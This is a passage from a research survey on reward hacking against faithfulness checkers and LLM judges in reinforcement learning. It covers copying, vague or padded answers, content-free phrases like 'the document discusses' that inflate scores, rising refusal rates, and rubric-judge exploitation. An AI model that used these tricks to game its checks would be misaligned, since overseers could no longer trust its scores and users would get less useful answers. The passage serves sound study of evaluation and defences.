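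When the source is given, K can be counted instead of guessed. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tests models on writing a text from a list of claims, and sets K to the length of the list. The Harrow source contains about four claims: the closure on Monday, the crack in one cable, the cost, and the expected reopening in May. The table applies K = 4 to the bridge answers and to the three ways of raising answer A's score. The last column replaces the count of supported facts with the share of the source's four claims that the answer conveys.

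| Answer | Share of supported sentences | F1@4 | F1 with the source's own claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the wrong month | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A, month corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, last sentence deleted | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| A, last sentence blurred | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| B, copied | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C, vague | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

F1@4 penalizes the deletion but not the blurring, because a vague supported claim counts as much as a precise one. It also gives C the same score as B. Padding can also raise the score, since repeating 64 times that Biden is human would earn a perfect F1@64 unless the duplicates were removed. Jiang and colleagues note that more facts in a text don't always mean better recall. Filtering the claims with Core before counting them should reduce the credit for repetition and the most obvious claims.

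Comparing an answer with a list of specific facts deals with both deletion and blurring. *Beyond Precision* (2026) does this for long answers by extracting reference facts from documents retrieved for the question and measuring how many the answer covers. The reference list has to be good and leave out facts that don't matter to the question. This is especially important for summaries, which are supposed to omit most of the source. A one-sentence summary of a long article would have very low recall against a list of every fact in the article, and a policy trained on that measure would learn to cram in details. A person or model first has to decide which facts a summary should contain, and entailment doesn't help with that.

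## What makes a checker accept text that the source does not support?

When a checker accepts text that the source does not support, it is often because the text resembles the supported examples in the checker's training data. A policy can learn to write text like this without getting its facts right. Copied and vague sentences, by contrast, usually pass because the source does support them.

### Copied wording as a stand-in for support

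A checker that measured only copying would seem fairly accurate, because most copied sentences are supported. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested whether two trained checkers did better than that. FactCC compares the summary with the article, while DAE judges each grammatical relation between words separately. The researchers used human faithfulness ratings for 16 summarization systems on CNN/DM news articles and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures order the summaries identically and 0 means that they are unrelated.

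| | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density | Pairs of systems ranked correctly | Same, among faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | similar to DAE | – | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | – | 0.28 | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Density, which measures only copying, agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both checkers followed density more closely than they did the human ratings. Part of that difference is expected, because human ratings contain noise and density does not. The ranking test gives clearer evidence, since neither checker beat density at telling which of two systems people had rated as more faithful. All three measures did worse than chance among systems that were both faithful and low in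 copying.

The last row shows a remedy. Durmus and colleagues trained a checker on FactCC's data with a second output to predict density from the checker's internal representation, and training changed the representation so that this prediction failed. On the faithful, low-copying systems, the new checker ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 27.7% for the same model without the second output. However, 59.2% is still not much better than chance.

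### Word overlap in the training data

Checkers probably accept unsupported text because of the examples that entailment models learn from. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described three rules of thumb that a model could learn from MNLI, a large crowdsourced entailment dataset, and counted the training examples that fit or contradict each one.

| Rule of thumb | What the premise supposedly entails | Resulting error | Examples that fit | Examples that contradict |
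|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

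Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. A model may not learn much even from the 261 contradicting examples, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about the word "not".

The researchers then generated 30,000 test pairs from templates, with the rule giving the right answer for only half of them. Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on that half, but their accuracy on the rest was mostly below 10%. BERT, the strongest of them, always misclassified pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" as entailment. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced these errors.

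In the Harrow bridge example, such a model could easily accept "The council found a crack in one cable", although in the source engineers found the crack. Every word of the sentence occurs in the source, so its coverage is 1, and its density is 5.0.

FactCC learned from different data with a similar bias. According to *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2021), FactCC's only paraphrased training examples came from translating sentences into another language and back, which changes little of the wording. Its training data therefore included few supported claims worded very differently from the source.

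A hypothesis can also contain cues that predict its label without any source. Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) found in *Fool Me Twice* that in FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, phrases such as "did not", "is only" and "incapable of" were strong signs that a claim was false. FEVER's supported claims include "Woody Allen is a person" and "The Shining was directed". A checker trained on such claims may learn to associate sentences that say very little with support.

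Eisenschlos and colleagues turned data collection into a game to get harder examples. One player writes a true or false claim about a Wikipedia page, and others try to spot the false claim in a pair. The writer earns more points the longer the others take and the more evidence they need, so writers earn little for a false claim that is easy to spot from its wording. The 12,968 claims collected this way contained far fewer telltale phrases.

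### One changed word

Chen and colleagues tested six checkers on claims that they had altered automatically. They replaced verbs and adjectives with their opposites, changed numbers, and swapped names, all of which could make a claim false. They also deleted clauses or phrases, which was meant to keep the claim true. They applied each of the four edits to six sets of claims, giving 24 test sets. In manually checked samples, more than 90% of the new labels were correct.

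One of the six sets consisted of sentences taken directly from the articles. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI classified 93% of them correctly. The researchers then replaced a word in each sentence with its opposite, which was meant to make the sentence false, but the model still accepted about 88% of them.

The researchers also retrained FactCC with 34,912 altered examples added to its training data. This is its accuracy on one set of machine-written summary sentences:

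| Test set | FactCC, half of its original data | Same data plus altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sentences | 88% | 88% |
| Opposites | 9% | 80% |
| Changed numbers | 52% | 87% |
| Swapped names | 82% | 87% |
| Deleted details | 86% | 97% |

FactCC was already good at catching swapped names because its original training data included them. That data had no examples of words swapped for their opposites, and FactCC missed 91% of those errors. The retrained version did much better on them and no worse on unaltered sentences, but its new training examples came from the same kinds of edits as the tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the checker would catch a type of error missing from its training data.

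### Phrases without content

The most direct evidence that scores can be inflated comes from Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*. They tested six checkers:

- QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers
- SummaC-Conv, which combines the verdicts of an entailment model
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which their developers trained specifically for judging text
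- ChatGPT-DA, a prompt that asks a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) for a consistency score

A small neural network was trained to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as the word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, the proportion of new words and the degree of compression. A summary counted as easy if the network was right and confident, and as hard if it was wrong but at least moderately confident. All six checkers did best on the easy summaries and considerably worse on the hard ones, with the sharpest drops for the older QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. This suggests that the checkers rely partly on the same surface features. But the hard group would also include any examples that people had labelled wrongly, which would lower every checker's score there.

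Next, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs typical of each checker's highest-scoring summaries, and from these they chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary is consistent with the document. Neither contains any information about the source.

On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases on their own scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from strong models such as GPT-4 and those from much weaker ones.

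The researchers also published some individual cases, which they describe as cherry-picked. In one, a sentence about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4 scored 0.33 with AlignScore. With the assertion of consistency added, it scored 0.76. The table compares the four published cases with the average of the two separate scores:

| Checker | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
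|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the simple average. These checkers wrongly accepted the phrase but did not necessarily score the original sentence any higher. The other two checkers gave combined scores above the average, so the phrase may have affected how they scored the whole text. In all four cases, the fraction of sentences scoring above one half would rise from 0 to 1/2.

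### Padding

Padding with true sentences works in a similar way. Suppose an answer consists of one false sentence, so it scores 0. If the model adds three sentences copied from the source, the score becomes 3/4, and the error is still there. In general, adding k supported sentences to an answer with n sentences and a score of R gives

$$R' = \frac{nR + k}{n+k} = R + \frac{k\,(1-R)}{n+k}$$

Extra sentences raise the score most for the worst answers. Adding three raises the score of the false one-sentence answer by 0.75, but raises that of a ten-sentence answer with a single error by only 0.02.

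When a false sentence is padded with sentences copied from the source, a checker that judges each sentence separately is right to accept the copied ones. The error comes from averaging their scores with the false sentence's score. A checker that gives one verdict on the whole text shouldn't raise its score, because the padded text is still unsupported. When Ramprasad and Wallace added an irrelevant source sentence to summaries with errors, the scores of every checker except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA rose disproportionately, in many cases by at least as much as after a real correction.

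A policy that can choose its own length has easier ways to raise its score than padding the answer with copied sentences. Under the linear formula from Pham and colleagues, replacing a sentence the model wrote itself with a copied one raises the expected score slightly more than adding a copied sentence, because the answer stays the same length. Deleting the false sentence from the padded answer would raise the score to 1. Padding is more attractive when another part of the reward forces the model to keep a risky sentence, for example because it contains the expected answer.

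### Newer checkers and long sources

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six checkers on science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as paraphrasing, simplifying and rephrasing with an equivalent negation. Scores from a newer 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck changed very little, but it still had trouble with these negations, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing.

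These tests mostly show checkers rejecting text that they should accept, which also happens in practice. *Bias in the Tails*, an April 2026 paper on summaries of résumés, re-examined 50 sentences that MiniCheck had scored low and found that most paraphrased what the résumé said. A checker that rejects good paraphrases and accepts unsupported sentences made of the source's words gives a policy two reasons to reuse those words.

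Long sources create another opportunity for error. Many systems, including the one that Mujahid and colleagues used, compare each sentence with several passages and keep the highest score. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a certain unsupported sentence 5% of the time for any one passage. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten passages would let it through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

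Real errors are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it still grows with the number of passages.

Conversations are also difficult for checkers. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared several methods on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries. The best had an F1 score of 0.362 and a precision of 0.224, so more than three quarters of its flags were wrong.

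### Prompted language models as checkers

The empty phrases and harmless rewording barely changed ChatGPT-DA's scores, and it consistently scored corrected summaries higher than the originals. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore consider it the most reliable of the six, though they caution that it may rely on prior knowledge instead of the source when scoring a summary.

One test used ConflictBank, a collection of Wikipedia facts and altered versions of them, in which each altered fact has a rewritten article that supports it. A faithful summary of an altered article states something false, while an unfaithful one may state something true. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases when the article was altered, compared with 0.2% when it was not. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also smaller for altered articles.

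Other models do much worse on a related task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 language models to grade answers against a given reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one that contradicted what the model had learned. A judge that follows its instructions should accept answers that match the new reference and reject those that match the old one. The figures below are for science questions where the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

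| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with step-by-step reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The largest losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't show that a judge accepted unsupported answers. But Llama-3.3-70B scored only 36.2%, so even if it wrongly rejected every matching answer, it must have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

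The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions when nothing conflicted with their knowledge. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem, and larger models were not reliably better. Reasoning before the verdict seems to have helped a great deal. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

*Task Matters* (2025) is less optimistic and warns that the bias may grow in newer models, citing GPT-5.2. Its evidence is indirect because it comes from how GPT-5.2 handles conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge, not from the model's verdicts as a judge. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge, but only on short facts with a one-line reference. Neither result settles how well a current model would check a summary against a long article.

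The bias matters most when the source is right and the model's knowledge is out of date. If a medical guideline changed last month, a policy that answers from memory could get a higher reward than one that follows the retrieved guideline. Ordinary benchmarks can hide this bias because their sources are mostly true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* suggests that some competing methods did well on medical questions because of their models' existing knowledge of which statements were plausible.

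Prompted models can also be very lenient. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, accepted 91 to 97% of the claims in two fact-checking benchmarks, so it would miss many of the unsupported ones.

### Are the inputs too unnatural to matter?

Ordinary summaries don't end with "The document discusses." Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge the objection that checkers can't be expected to score such text sensibly because it lies outside what they were trained on. They reply that developers present these checkers as able to judge any document and summary. MiniCheck can be very accurate on ordinary answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a method that uses it scored 0.926 and 0.987 when reliable evidence was available, where 1 would mean that every correct answer ranked above every wrong one.

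The objection is reasonable for a monitor that only scores normal text. It is weaker for a reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well and so can lead a policy to produce text that nobody tested the checker on. The chatbot that just repeated "hunting" is an example.

How far a policy goes in that direction depends on how likely the text was before training. The formula for the best policy under Roit and colleagues' reward gives a rough estimate. With α = 0.1, raising the checker's probability from 0.33 to 0.76 makes a summary about 1,800 times as likely relative to others. If the starting model adds the phrase to one summary in a million, the phrase will still be rare after training. A more typical rise, from 0.6 to 0.7, makes a summary only four times as likely. Without a KL penalty, the reward has no term that keeps the phrase rare.

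Other errors need no unusual text at all, such as the unsupported names and job titles that Roit and colleagues' checker accepted.

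## How can a real gain be told from a gamed one?

Training against a checker makes its scores a poor measure of the result. The algorithm reinforces every text the checker accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, so most of the errors left after training are ones it cannot detect. This helps explain the wide gap between the checker's scores and the human ratings in Roit and colleagues' study. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization moves a policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

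Even mild selection has this effect. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, sampled four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest citation recall, the share of sentences that an entailment model classifies as supported by the passages they cite. People then judged the same property.

| Citation recall | Automatic | Human |
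|---|---|---|
| ASQA, one answer | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| ASQA, best of four | 83.9 | 79.3 |
| ELI5, one answer | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| ELI5, best of four | 63.0 | 59.7 |

Before selection, the automatic score was within 2 points of the human one. Afterwards it was 4.6 points too high on ASQA and 3.3 on ELI5. The selected answers were better supported, but on ASQA the real gain was only about half the gain in the automatic score.

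### Controls that copy by design

Human ratings solve only part of the problem. People also rate copied text as more faithful, usually rightly, so a higher rating doesn't show that a model has become better at writing in its own words. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares each summarizer with a control that copies about as much but wasn't specially trained for faithfulness.

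They used two datasets. Gigaword pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline, and WikiHow pairs a paragraph of instructions with a one-sentence summary. For each dataset, they sorted the training examples by the coverage of the reference summaries, divided them into quarters, and fine-tuned the same 406-million-parameter model on each quarter. Three crowdworkers then judged whether each summary was faithful, for 200 articles per model. These are the Gigaword controls:

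| Trained on | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter that copies least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter that copies most | 86.9% | 89.2% |

The line through these four points is the faithfulness-abstractiveness curve. It shows how faithful a summarizer can become just by copying more, so a system has made real progress only if it lies above the curve.

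The researchers tested two published methods against the curve. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. The DAE method trains only on the words that the DAE checker accepts. The distances from the curve in the table are calculated using straight lines between neighbouring controls. They are also based on the assumption that the coverage and faithfulness columns are swapped in the paper's table of WikiHow controls, as the paper's other figures suggest.

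| System | Gigaword: coverage | Faithful | Distance from curve | WikiHow: coverage | Faithful | Distance from curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 | 82.8% | 86.9% | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 | 84.9% | 87.8% | −0.9 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 | 84.2% | 88.8% | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 | 78.7% | 87.8% | +1.2 |

Both published methods beat the ordinary model, but Loss Truncation stayed below the curve on both datasets, and DAE rose above it only on WikiHow.

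Ladhak and colleagues' selector summarizes the article with each of the four controls and scores the results with a checker fine-tuned on the human ratings. Among the summaries that pass a threshold, it returns the one that copies least. It copied less than the ordinary model on both datasets and was slightly more faithful. When the researchers used the human ratings instead of the checker to choose summaries, faithfulness on Gigaword reached 98.0% at a coverage of 63.6%. At least one of the four summaries was therefore almost always faithful, but the checker often failed to find it.

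Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the published gains came from copying. The Gigaword figures only partly support this. Loss Truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points and coverage by 3.4, but along the curve that much extra copying raises faithfulness by only about 0.6 points. The ordinary model started well below the curve. The comparison does show that a developer could have matched Loss Truncation by training on a more extractive part of the data. The distances from the curve are also small, given that each faithfulness score is based on 200 summaries and has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

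The curve controls for copying but not for vagueness. In one published example, the article recommends at least eight glasses of water a day. The ordinary model wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", and the selector chose a version with "fluids" instead of "water". A broader word that isn't in the article lowers coverage, and the article usually still supports it, so it can lift a system above the curve even though the summary is less informative.

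Building controls also requires reference texts that vary in how much they copy. For long answers, Pham and colleagues instead measure the error rate of authored sentences only. They also count the supported authored sentences in each answer, because a model can lower its error rate by writing less. After GRPO with a KL penalty, the error rate of Qwen3.5-4B's authored sentences fell from 7.0% to 3.1%, averaged over five question sets. But supported authored sentences fell from 2.16 to 1.59 per answer, and answers shrank from 104 words to 59.

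### Checkers from other model families

A held-out checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the training checker, and models that share pretraining tend to share mistakes. Pham and colleagues therefore measured the error rate with Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family than the reward's checker. Their count of supported sentences is less independent because it relies on a smaller version of the MiniCheck model used in the reward.

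Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far a training judge and an independent panel come to disagree. Their reward is a rubric score rather than an entailment score. Each medical or science question has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Like the share of supported sentences, this reward averages many yes-or-no verdicts from a model.

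The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers by the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated

$$E = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

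They call this the exploitation rate. Because all three models must reject a criterion for it to count, the rate is probably an underestimate.

| Training verifier | Agreement with panel (medical / science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

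By the end of training with the weak verifier, about two thirds or more of the new credit was for criteria the whole panel rejected. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on the medical questions. Scores on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, confirmed the pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316. The weak verifier's own reward did not reveal the problem, since it was highest at or just before the end of training.

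The panel makes mistakes too. On answers graded by medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores (which weight passes and failures equally) between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. It is therefore unclear how often the panel was right when it disagreed with the strong verifier. The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never stated, or matched the topic instead of the specific claim. If the panel models also make some of these mistakes, they would miss the same errors.

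*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes measuring the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. The same measure would work equally well for sentences. Its protocol also tracks the original training reward, because a remedy that merely slows training would also reduce the disagreement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to observe when a policy starts to exploit them. A developer could do the same with an entailment checker, for example by making it accept any sentence that contains a certain phrase.

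### Judging the whole answer

Rescoring the answers with a different checker exposes errors in the original checker. To find a gap in the objective itself, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the judges and removed the rubric. They asked a panel of three models to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

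On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy wrote more because the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to things it should avoid. A faithfulness score has the opposite bias and favors saying less.

The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the result, because they required the models to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench's questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions.

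Pham and colleagues made a similar comparison for faithfulness rewards. Two judge models from different families chose between answers from the trained and original models, with each pair presented in both orders. The researchers fixed the judging instructions before running the judges on any trained model's answers, so they could not adjust the instructions to suit the result. GRPO with a KL penalty raised the average reward from 83.5 to 92.7, but the trained model's answers won only 43.6% of comparisons with one judge and 43.4% with the other, counting ties as half a win.

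### How benchmarks guard against empty and copied answers

Gao and colleagues built their benchmark, ALCE, so that a system has to do well on three separate measures:

- Fluency is a comparison between the generated answers and human-written text, using a metric called MAUVE.
- Correctness on ASQA is the exact-match score. On ELI5, it is the share of three reference claims that the answer entails.
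- Citation quality combines citation recall with precision, which falls when an answer cites irrelevant passages.

The ELI5 measure reverses the usual roles by treating the generated answer as the premise and the reference claim as the hypothesis. A vague answer fails because it doesn't entail a specific claim.

Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts. One system returned the top retrieved passage as its answer, and another returned that passage's first two sentences. Both had almost perfect citation scores. The full passage scored low on fluency because it was much longer than a human answer, and the two sentences scored low on correctness because they covered few of the expected answers. The fluency check seems to be the weaker safeguard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that MAUVE, the fluency metric, is sensitive to length and can be unstable, so a copied passage of normal length might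 pass.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the source. ChatGPT scored 38.3 on ASQA without any passages and 40.4 with them, and on ELI5 it did better without them. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) adds a stricter measure that counts correct information only if the retrieved passages support it. *FineRef* (2026) reports it alongside the original three measures.

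The benchmark in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes empty answers in the score itself. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models decide whether a response sufficiently addresses the request, and a response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate even when the document supports every word. In one example, the question is why a company's revenue fell, and the response mentions only that the company "faced challenges". A response that does address the request is accurate only if every claim is grounded. The final score averages the three judges' results.

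This rule would catch an answer like "A bridge was closed", but it can't distinguish a barely sufficient answer from a thorough one. The judges also wrongly accepted 32%, 45% and 56% of the ungrounded responses in a test against human labels, even with the best prompt found for each. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that uses newer judges and a revised prompt but keeps the rule about unresponsive answers.

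### The checks applied to the bridge answers

Suppose the question is "Why is the Harrow bridge closed, and when will it reopen?" and the model wrote answer A before training. Two gamed training runs might produce B and C, while the last version of A is a real improvement. The support scores again assume an ideal checker, and the bottom row shows how a careful reader would probably rank the answers.

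| Check | A, wrong month | B, copied | C, vague | A, month corrected | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out support | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Supported authored sentences | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | B, C |
| Copy share | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Vacuous share | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | C |
| Length in words | 34 | 14 | 7 | 34 | B, C |
| Refuses to answer | no | no | no | no | none |
| Gives the right month | no | no | no | yes | A, B, C |
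| Whole-answer preference | 2nd or 3rd | 2nd or 3rd | 4th | 1st | C, perhaps B |

The order of A and B in the bottom row depends on whether the reader thinks a wrong month is worse than no month. The refusal check flags nothing here, but it would flag an output stating that the source gives no reopening date.

These checks can also flag a good answer. If the question were only "Why is the Harrow bridge closed?", B would be a complete reply, but it would fail the checks on copying, length and authored sentences. Pham and colleagues therefore compare averages over a question set. They conclude that a policy has taken a shortcut if its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate is more than 3 points above the original model's, or if its answers average less than 85% of the original model's word count.

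## Do penalties, ensembles and combined rewards stop the gaming?

Researchers have tried four defences that keep the checker and change the reward around it. Two are penalties, one for drifting from the original model and one for copying. The third averages the scores of several checkers, and the fourth rewards detail and relevance as well as faithfulness. Most reduced the problem they targeted, but the policy often learned another way to raise its score.

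### The KL penalty

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B using GRPO, with the share of supported sentences as the reward and a KL penalty at the algorithm's default weight (β = 0.04). Another run kept the KL penalty and added a penalty for copying.

| Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA | Before training | KL penalty | KL and copy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Copy share | 38.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
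| Vacuous share | 21.5% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 60 | 37 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

The KL penalty prevented the rise in copying that plain GRPO had caused, and exact match fell by 4 points instead of 18. But refusals more than doubled, answers became 18% shorter, and more of the supported sentences were vacuous.

The formula for the best policy, given earlier for Roit and colleagues' reward, explains why the penalty can't separate good answers from gamed ones. For a reward R(y) and a starting model π₀, it becomes

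$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model refuses a question 6% of the time, and the checker scores refusals 1 and every other answer 0.75. With β = 0.04, the formula makes a refusal about 520 times as likely relative to the other answers, so the model would refuse 97% of the time. With β = 0.4, the factor is only 1.9 and the refusal rate 11%. But a correct answer that scored 1 would also become only 1.9 times as likely relative to answers that scored 0.75.

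Pham and colleagues conclude that no value of the penalty weight β removes the shortcuts, because a stronger penalty shrinks both the shortcuts and the gain in reward. They trained with only one non-zero value, so nobody knows how much real improvement a stronger penalty would preserve. Their training was also too short to reach the optimum in the formula. Roit and colleagues varied their penalty and found that summaries became shorter as they weakened it.

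The shortcut also depended on the model. These are averages over five question sets, each giving the value before training, with the KL penalty, and with both penalties:

| Model | Copy share (%) | Refusals (%) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1 / 27.2 / 6.2 | 4.9 / 23.3 / 79.7 | 97 / 83 / 29 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8 / 22.7 / 19.7 | 5.3 / 43.9 / 28.1 | 104 / 59 / 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 41.3 / 15.5 | 4.7 / 4.0 / 7.0 | 50 / 49 / 40 |
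| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 / 49.4 / 18.9 | 4.3 / 3.2 / 7.5 | 53 / 51 / 38 |

With the KL penalty alone, the Qwen models refused more and the Llama models copied more. The Llama models already copied more before training, which fits the formula, since it multiplies habits the model already has. The formula doesn't explain why only the Qwen models learned to refuse, because all four models started with similar refusal rates. The Qwen models refused 44 to 76% of the questions in ELI5 and ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, compared with at most 28% in the other sets. The original models also made the most errors on ELI5 and ExpertQA, so an accepted refusal gained the most there.

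### What the theorem on KL penalties covers

Pham and colleagues also cite a theoretical result about the limits of KL penalties. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward U as the sum of an answer's true usefulness V and an error X. They consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

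Their main theorem is that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the original model but, with a small probability c/t, gives an answer whose reward is above a very high threshold t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however high t is.

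The KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were originally. The table shows it for c = 1 and two invented reward distributions. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the first, which is heavy-tailed, and e⁻ᵗ in the second, which is light-tailed.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
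| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence needed for the same gain in reward shrinks towards zero as t grows. Since the policy rarely departs from the original model, its answers are hardly more useful on average, provided that usefulness is light-tailed. With a light-tailed reward, a tiny divergence can produce only a tiny gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's usefulness grow without limit.

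The warning about heavy tails doesn't apply to a faithfulness score, because a share of supported sentences can't exceed 1. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.07. Roit and colleagues' reward, the logarithm of a probability, has no lower limit but can't rise above zero, so it can't have a heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as one way to prevent the problem.

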